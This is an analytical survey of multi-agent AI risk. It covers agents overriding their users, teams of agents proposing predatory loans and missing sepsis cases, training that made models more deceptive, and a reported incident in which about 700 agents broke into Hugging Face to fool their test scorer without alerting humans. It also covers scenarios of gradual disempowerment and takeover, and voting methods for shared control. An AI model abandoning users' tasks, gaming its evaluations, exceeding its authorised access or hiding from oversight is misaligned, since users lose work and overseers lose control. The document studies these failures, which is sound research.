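Agents that make a truce can still disobey their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers then gave up the tasks their own users had set. The software could be in only one language, so at least two of the three users had to be disappointed, but the agents decided which ones. In many of the other peaceful episodes, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which seems better.

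### Teams that serve one user

These conflicts may not depend on agents having different principals. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether agents catch each other's mistakes when one company runs them as a team with a common goal. They compared a team with a single agent running the same model on 12 tasks.

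In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a business consultancy. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies, so the profitable answer was often harmful. An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for "ethics", meaning how well it fitted the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers scored this software by running it.

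One client was a regional bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers on the grounds that this was predatory, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed identifying customers in poor areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, while attracting as little attention from regulators as possible. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

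Part of the difference arose because refusals get a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. But when Shen and colleagues removed all refusals from the consultancy results, the gap only fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing where they came from also gave the teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

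The agents' conversations suggest how this happened. A manager divided the work, and an agent that only had to estimate revenue or search the web usually didn't consider who might get hurt. Some agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections never reached the final proposal.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, did much better on most of the tasks:

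| Task | Ethics score lost by working as a team, Opus 4.1 | The same for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than its predecessor both alone and in teams, so the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models, but these were poor test cases because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the team's procedures.

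A follow-up study makes it look doubtful that the problem will disappear as models improve, despite the results for Opus 4.5. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on a version of the sepsis task with two stated goals that could not both be met. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even treating only the 27 patients needed to meet the first goal would have brought the average to $1,445.

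Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. That is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28, on a task whose instructions described a missed case as fatal. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for the much older Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model does alone, or even from a team's results on a different task.

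Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders may fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any agent's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Teams organised this way made about the same trade-offs as single agents. The model didn't change, so how a company organises its agents can matter as much as which ones it uses.

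A safeguard that reduces harm with one model can increase it with another. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studies models that refuse harmful requests when working alone but may pass them on to other agents when they can. Making it possible to trace who was accountable reduced harmful delegation by a DeepSeek model from 65.3% to 6.1%. With GPT-5, the same safeguard increased the rate at which agents fully carried out the task from 36.7% to 53.1%. The two results use different measures of harm, so they don't show which model was safer.

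Teams can also fail when there is no conflict between profit and ethics. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favoured the better one. Most models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of episodes. Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85%, compared with nearly 100% for a single agent that had all the facts.

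### Who speaks first

The order in which agents give their opinions can also change a decision. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess 5,760 fictional credit applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each saw the earlier agents' views, and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders with the same model in every role.

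Teams approved the fewest applications when the risk manager spoke first and the most when the data scientist did. Large models almost never disagreed with the earlier agents. Bajaj and colleagues interpret this as blind deference, but four copies of a model might also agree because they would each have reached the same conclusion alone.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the paper's figures conflict. For small models, it reports approval rates from 67% to above 95% in one sentence and a spread of 59 percentage points in another. For large models, it reports a spread of 14 points in one place and more than 21 in another. All the models were also older open-weight ones.

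When the agents voted separately and a judge combined their votes, the order no longer mattered. But with the smallest model, this method approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. A much larger model from the same family approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit, so it still distinguished between the two groups. This result undercuts the claim in the paper's full title that safety does not depend on model scale.

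### Training a model to win

Competition can also change the models themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. The audience was another AI model playing 20 different people. For each product, candidate or news story, each model wrote two drafts, the audience chose between them, and training made the model more likely to produce text like the chosen draft. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each draft.

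The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. No one sold anything, however. The 6.3% means that the audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's about 56.3% of the time, when 50% would be a tie. The two numbers also come from different versions of the training. For elections, the summary combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation. Comparing like with like, the second version of the training had these effects:

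| Task and model | How often the audience preferred the trained model | False or misleading content, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is in the last row and is a large relative increase from a low starting point. Misleading content increased in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

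The experiment supports a different argument from the insurers' game. The insurers' AI systems stayed faithful, and the harm came from how their choices combined. El and Zou's models became less truthful because of what they learned from the audience, which would be a problem even if only one company trained its models this way. Competition gives companies a reason to do so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

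In the largest known case of AI agents causing harm together, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. About 95% of the participants were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

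The agents were assigned to break into practice software through a particular flaw. This was impossible for many of them, so they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

The agents took one another's behaviour into account in their reasoning. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The AI systems labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for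 the others, occasionally after heavy pressure.

Very few agents resisted. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. METR found that three to six considered alerting a human, but none did.

METR didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of its analysis and couldn't rule out that the model had misrepresented the actions of other agents, including copies of itself. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances, so they may have mistaken messages from other agents for legitimate instructions.

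The incident is good evidence that agents can do more harm together than alone. METR says the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached by itself. But the incident is poor evidence that *aligned* agents do harm together, because many of these agents were already trying to cheat on their test when they discovered the others. Something was wrong with them individually, and the group gave them more ways to act on it.

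### A limit of alignment, or unfinished work?

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", meaning that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned as a group. Some researchers use "collective alignment" to mean that interacting systems, taken together, act as intended. But none of these experiments shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

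Shen and colleagues showed that a model that behaves well when it handles a whole task can behave worse when it handles only part of one. The evidence has a serious gap, because this worse behavior may come from the individual model rather than the team. A lone agent asked only to estimate the revenue from the bank's new loans might also ignore the borrowers. Giving lone agents the same narrow jobs that team members had would help separate the effect of the team from the effect of the job.

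If the fault is in the model, developers can try to train it away, and there are signs of progress. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on 11 of the 12 tasks, and Mythos 5 was much better than older models at making peace and at sharing what it knew. Progress is uneven, as Mythos Preview's sepsis results show, but that is normal for unfinished work. The training will be difficult to get right because an agent that never looks beyond its assigned job will miss dangers to the whole system, while one that freely goes beyond it may do what OpenAI's agent did to the Medicare portal. Developers will at least have to test models in teams as well as individually.

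Unfinished work is a convincing explanation when all the agents serve one user. That user has a single set of intentions, so it is clear what the team should do. She also has the authority and a reason to put one agent in charge of safety. Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy worked under these conditions.

It is much less convincing for the two insurers. Their AI systems have no fault to correct, and making them more faithful to their companies would change nothing. If they were trained to improve the joint result, they would no longer be aligned in the narrow sense. Companies might not buy them either, because a company whose system always recommended human review would earn 0 against a rival whose system did not. A fine of more than 1 for dropping review would work better, because each system would then recommend keeping review whatever the rival did, with no change to either system.

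The experiments are much weaker evidence for this second kind of failure than for the first. The price-fixing agents are the closest example, but they were copies of AI models in a small artificial market. None of the experiments shows a danger to human survival, or what would happen if such systems ran most of an economy. The insurers' game proves that faithful systems can make all their principals worse off, but people have solved many such problems by watching one another, making agreements and passing laws. Faithful AI systems might help people do the same if their principals asked for that instead of advice on beating a rival.

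## Could an economy of obedient AI systems remove humans from control?

A fine would solve the two insurers' problem only if people still control a government that can impose it. Some researchers think competition could gradually take that control away even if every AI system does what it is told. Companies and governments would replace people with AI one task at a time because it was faster or cheaper, and eventually people would have too little influence to reverse the change.

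### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells this as a story in several versions. In the first, technology companies turn a new algorithm into software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, even settling conflicts among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they can keep going without input from other companies. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

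Each company roughly aims to produce as much as possible, but its real objectives are encoded in opaque software that early training tuned for good business results. People have little to complain about at first because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Then the companies abandon banks as too slow and trade in digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Competition law doesn't stop them because judges look for harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

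In the second version, companies automate their engineers first, and one of them later builds the software that replaces managers. In the third, the banks survive by automating themselves, and regulators demand more detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the new companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries copy them or lose importance. Eventually governments can stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them, and this version ends in extinction, as the other two do.

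In every version, faster companies displace slower ones, and waiting for a person slows a company down. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a social process that continues no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people may lead at different times, and someone who stops to look in a shop window will hurry to catch up.

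Critch suggests looking for the control loop that keeps such a process going. A thermostat, which turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold, is a simple example. In the Production Web, a company that keeps people in charge takes longer to make deals and loses business. Either its owners automate it or its customers move to a company that has already automated. Either way, more of the economy runs without people, and the companies that still employ them face even faster rivals. Aligning or closing one company would leave this loop intact. Critch thinks reducing the competitive pressure on every company could be easier than getting one company to resist it, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group into leaving a restaurant than to talk one member into leaving the group. He still considers work on individual systems valuable and arguably necessary.

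The three versions are not independent evidence, since one person made up all of them and gave them the same ending. They also rely on companies always making the most efficient change available. But a large enough company can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against a company that gets rid of its staff.

### Why would an obedient company stop serving its owners?

Christiano objected in the comments that the companies in the story are simply misaligned. A company that obeyed its shareholders would also automate everything, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. But its aim would be to earn money for the shareholders, and it would hand the money over when they asked. Competition can explain why companies produce and invest so much, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds.

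He also asked for an example of a single decision that an aligned automated chief executive would get wrong. If many companies were heading for a disaster that none of their owners wanted, he would expect such an executive to explain this to the board. If people were running out of food and oxygen, he would expect aligned systems to work as hard at securing these as they would at supplying factories with electricity.

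Critch might answer that an executive who spends money on people will lose to one who reinvests everything. Christiano thought this effect was far too weak to matter. In his example, the average saver reinvests 99% of income, and one group reinvests only 95% because it spends more on its people. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

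If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is even smaller. The group's growth rate is 95/99 of the economy's, so its wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and its share falls to about 69% of what it was. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that wars do too. He thought competition was more likely to cause harm through war or a scramble for resources in space.

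By the same formula, competition would matter if waiting for human approval halved a company's growth rate. The company would grow only 100-fold (10,000^0.5) while the economy grew 10,000-fold, so its share of the economy would fall to 1% of what it was. Feeding and housing everyone could still be a minor expense for a rich economy, even if waiting for human approval prevented most of a company's growth. Christiano's example therefore supports the idea that people could remain well off, but it gives less reason to think they could remain in charge.

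Critch's reply was mostly about this second kind of cost. He agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. But he imagined a company board that meets regularly with an automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act without them more often. The system warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never agree to stop, and antitrust law may make an agreement harder to reach.

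This is a better example of obedient AI removing people from control than the original story, because the system follows its principals' orders and warns them of the downsides. Christiano still called the system misaligned. In his view, a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

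Critch then described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficiency above everything else develops within A, too gradually to alarm the leaders of either culture. The subculture makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up.

Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but also invest in order to have influence later. Critch gave two reasons. People who care about flourishing would often find it easiest to copy the power-seekers or invest in them. And people or machines with one simple goal may cooperate more easily than people with many complicated ones. Christiano doubted the second reason. He argued that if an American manufacturer shared its methods with a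 Chinese rival because both loved production, it would lose money, so competition should weed out such generosity. Critch answered that two companies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. This answer is weak because any two profitable companies could make that deal, whatever they valued.

They did not settle the disagreement. Another participant suggested that it depended on how hard it would be to realign the automated executive. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the system was probably only slightly misaligned and the boards' problem was mainly competition. If it took a large part of the original training effort, Christiano's description would fit better.

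### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) makes a broader argument. Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions have never been able to function without people. AI could remove that dependence by replacing people in many small steps, and gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence that would follow.

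Each part of the argument extends something that people have already observed:

| | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Pay for work has made up about 60% of US output for over a century | AI will push this share towards zero |
| Culture | A chatbot's personality spread to other companies' models | AI will keep ideas alive that ruin the people who hold them |
| State | Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens | Governments that live on AI profits will stop answering to theirs |
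| All three | The tobacco industry used its wealth to influence laws and attitudes | Losses of influence in one area will spread to the others until nobody can reverse them |

Companies make what people want mainly because people have money, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work. If AI did the work for less, that income would stop. Several pressures favour AI even where it is no better than people at the work. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people but few such rules for AI. Once students and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in learning or teaching it, which makes people easier to replace.

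In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not mean that workers are safe. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites several economic models that predict a steep fall in labour's share of income after full automation. It also predicts that inequality will grow by default, because the ability to work is widely spread while a few people own most of the capital. These predictions assume AI that can do every job better than people, so they aren't evidence of whether or when such AI will exist.

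People might get richer while losing control of the economy. If an economy that once served only people grew 100-fold while people's income doubled, they would be much better off but would control only 2% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because automated companies outbid them for land and energy.

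The cultural argument compares ideas and customs to organisms that live on human hosts. A custom that destroyed the community practising it would usually die out with that community, which limited how harmful customs could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read texts could remove this limit. The evidence so far is slight. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat encountered a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Later models learned from the many accounts people wrote of it, and a few lines of prompting can now make another company's model behave like Sydney. Sydney did little damage and spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is a poor example of a culture that no longer needs humans.

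States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need led governments to provide schools and extend political rights. The need also gives people a last resort, because police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that obeyed their government perfectly would not refuse, so in this part of the argument, success at technical alignment increases the danger.

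*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions will come to see human deliberation as a harmful delay and eliminate it. The paper is about governments around 2049, so this claim is also conjecture. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells a story in which robots become legal persons, take over most remaining work and eventually outnumber humans as both consumers and voters. People could prevent this outcome fairly easily by denying robots the right to vote.

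The state could make up for what people lose in the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would meet people's basic needs, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Letting the state protect culture would similarly give it power over what citizens read and believe. A country that limited AI to protect its people's influence might also fall behind countries that didn't. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to at best delay disempowerment unless countries coordinate, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

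### What people hand over to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for an early form of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic. The paper counts a person as disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered.

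The researchers used AI to rate each conversation for its potential to have such effects, because they usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. The most common severe problem, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, was that the conversation could distort the user's picture of reality. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or their way of life. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its answer word for word and came straight back for the next message. A few later regretted it, including one who wrote, "it wasn't me".

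Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations on which users chose to send feedback, and the kind of people who do so may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use people's ratings to train models, so they could end up rewarding behaviour that disempowers users.

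None of this measures influence over an economy or a state, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. They expect people working with AI to outcompete people working alone before AI alone does. If the people working with AI had let it distort their judgement, important work would begin to reflect values nobody holds. The study doesn't test whether people whose judgement is distorted in this way outcompete others.

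Kulveit and colleagues list figures that would be more relevant, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money they spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. A steady rise in these wouldn't prove that people were losing control, because owners might be delegating work they could easily take back. Researchers would also have to find out what happens when owners try to take it back.

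### Would a loyal AI for everyone be enough?

A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* found it hard to tell whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get an AI system aligned with them, or think that people would lose influence even if everyone did.

The first belief is well grounded. Companies and governments build and deploy most AI, and a system that obeys a ministry will pursue the ministry's aims even where they differ from the citizens'. This is a serious problem, but it is mainly about whom AI systems obey.

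The second belief is harder to defend, because people with loyal AI representatives could also own shares in automated companies and live on the dividends. Skeptics point out that a fund that owns today's companies may not own the ones that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and powerful and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so their history is a better precedent for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

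*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI might handle many problems better and even give people more effective control over their situation. It also asks whether people could deal with gradual problems as they arise, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond.

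Both points depend on whether people can take back the power to decide. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate hasn't lost control of her life, because she can refuse the next operation. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would gradually lose the power to refuse. If they are right, the slow pace would help only if people acted while they still could refuse.

Extinction requires a further step beyond a loss of influence. In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave a probability of at least 10% that competing cultures would give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He was more pessimistic in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), where, as quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gave a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that people will gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 40 percentage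 points of this between 2030 and 2040, or 44 in another version of the essay, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. These figures are personal judgements. He expects this outcome partly because he thinks an increasingly powerful share of humanity will be "okay with that". To the extent that his forecast depends on principals who accept a terrible outcome, making AI systems more obedient would not prevent it.

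A commenter on the same essay doubted that automated industry would be what killed humanity if people had solved how to control AI. The commenter argued that technology capable of running a whole economy without people could also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, so something else would probably happen first. This objection challenges Critch's account of how humanity would die more than his fear that it would.

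### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual loss of control for treating the public as passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or independence may form movements, and others whose income depends on AI may organise against them. He considers conflict between these groups more likely than a smooth decline.

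His historical examples include the Luddites, who were English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He thinks today's workers may be better placed to organise, since many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled. American screenwriters, for instance, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

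Jedlička also doubts that AI would have the same effects everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can directly control how companies deploy AI. He therefore expects countries to take different paths, which might branch or reverse.

Jedlička's most original point is that predictions can change what happens. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If people believe that AI is about to overtake them, they may force governments to restrict it, which would make the prediction wrong. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" because the expectation of powerful AI would cause a sudden break in society before the AI arrived.

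The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and protest and explain why each might fail. But they say little about the conditions under which resistance would succeed, so their case for an irreversible loss of control is incomplete. Jedlička doesn't supply those conditions either. He offers his historical cases as aids to thought, not as proof, and acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for years before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently.

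The timing of resistance may matter more than its strength. The screenwriters could strike because the studios needed scripts, and a government has to listen to protesters more carefully if it needs their taxes. Both kinds of leverage shrink as AI takes over the work. People therefore have the most power to resist early on, but they also have the least reason to resist then, because goods are getting cheaper and wages may still be rising.

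## Whom should an AI system obey when its stakeholders disagree?

If AI systems take over work that governments now need soldiers and officials to do, who gives those systems orders will matter for existential safety as well as fairness. A person in sole charge of a powerful system may accept a risk of extinction that everyone else would refuse. People who expect to have no say over a rival's system have a reason to rush to build their own. And if a small group used obedient AI to seize power permanently, everyone else would lose control over the future, even if nobody died.

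### Sharing control instead of racing for it

Critch and Krueger argue that developers would race less if several of them could control one system together. Developers race partly because the winner alone decides how people first use a powerful new technology. If the system also took instructions from the losers, losing would be less bad for them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would count as lower enmity between the teams, which lets the leader take more precautions and still win. However, the losers would have to believe that their share of control was real.

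Shared control may also restrain risk-taking. Suppose a government would accept some risk of catastrophe to further a political aim. A company that shares control of the system would also suffer from the catastrophe, but it might not care about the aim. If both have to agree, the decision reflects both parties' interest in safety but only the government's interest in the aim. Each may also notice dangers that the other missed.

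This works best when the parties are tempted by different things. Two ministries that want the same weapon won't restrain each other much. Even parties with different aims might each tolerate the other's gamble in return for their own, which would expose the public to both. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that when institutions collaborate, one's failure can bring down its partners, members can talk themselves into a shared mistake, and they can collude against everyone outside the group. Competition law is meant to prevent such collusion, but it could also hinder useful sharing.

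### When the majority has no answer

People who share control need a way to settle disagreements, and majority voting doesn't always provide one. Suppose a developer, a safety agency and a defence ministry jointly control a new system and rank three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Deploy now | Deploy with limits | Wait |
| Safety agency | Deploy with limits | Wait | Deploy now |
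| Defence ministry | Wait | Deploy now | Deploy with limits |

The ministry would prefer that nobody have the system yet. But if it is released anyway, the ministry doesn't want a restricted version while foreign rivals build a full one.

The developer and the ministry prefer deploying now to deploying with limits. The developer and the agency prefer deploying with limits to waiting. The agency and the ministry prefer waiting to deploying now. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so whichever option a system told to obey the majority chose, a majority would prefer a different one.

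If the three vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result, even if everyone votes honestly. If they first choose between limits and waiting, limits wins and then loses to deploying now. Starting with deploying now against limits leads to waiting, and starting with waiting against deploying now leads to limits. An AI system that set the order would have the same power.

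The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting method avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem is about methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He asked for four things:

- The method works for any rankings that people might have.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
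- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

The only methods that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always prefers whatever one particular person prefers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this result is usually avoided by relaxing the last condition and letting people's views of other options count.

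Arrow's theorem shows that no method has all four properties for every possible set of rankings, but a particular group may never run into a cycle. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an AI system must obey a dictator or can't serve many people. It also leaves out how strongly people feel, which some other methods take into account.

Relaxing the last condition leaves many methods to choose from, and they can disagree. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank options A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known methods pick three different winners:

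| Method | How it works | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second place | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places, then count again | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Compare options in pairs, and ignore the narrowest majority in a cycle | B, C, A |

Nearly everyone would rank human extinction last, and any method that respects unanimity would do the same. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest that people with different values will find it easier to agree on what counts as misaligned than on what counts as aligned. But the developer and the safety agency may still disagree about how likely each option is to cause extinction. Votes can help with such questions of fact too, and Conitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that groups generally answer them more accurately when they draw on diverse people.

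### The voting method in existing models

AI developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train models, although they seldom describe it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the AI to produce answers with high scores. The standard method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r(y) is the score of answer y and σ is a function that turns any difference in scores into a probability.

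The method treats disagreement as noise around one correct set of scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people really want different things. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, where an answer does well if people often prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours compromises over answers that some people love and others hate.

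It also makes the result sensitive to near-duplicate options. In the three stakeholders' choice, every option at first wins two-thirds of the votes against one alternative and one-third against the other, so all three tie with an average of 1/2. Suppose somebody adds a reworded copy of "deploy with limits", and people are indifferent between the two versions. "Deploy now" gets two-thirds against each version and one-third against waiting, so its average rises to 5/9. Waiting falls to 4/9 and both versions of limits stay at 1/2, so "deploy now" wins even though nobody has changed their mind.

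Later training can turn this small difference into a large one. In the standard formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the AI starts equally likely to recommend each of the four answers and β is 10, it ends up recommending "deploy now" about 71% of the time. This is an extreme, invented case, and the people who rate answers for AI companies don't usually vote on what to deploy. But AI models often write many versions of one answer, so near-duplicates are common in real data.

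A better formula would still leave open whose preferences should go into it. Developers have often recruited raters through online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone the system affects, then either select a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect delegates. Someone would have to speak for small children and others who can't easily express a preference.

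### Alternatives to adding up preferences

Combining preferences is one of four main answers to the problem of many stakeholders, and real arrangements could mix them.

| Answer | Who takes part | How they settle conflicts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social choice | Everyone affected, a sample of them, or their delegates | A voting method combines their preferences | The choice of method or of options can decide the result |
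| Fair process | People with a claim on how the system behaves | They follow a procedure that people with different values can accept | They may not agree on which procedure is fair |
| Public input into a model's rules | Members of the public whom the developer consults | The developer turns their answers into written rules | The developer can ignore them, and the rules may conflict |
| Joint consent | Institutions that each hold part of the control | The system acts only when enough of them agree | They can block one another or collude |

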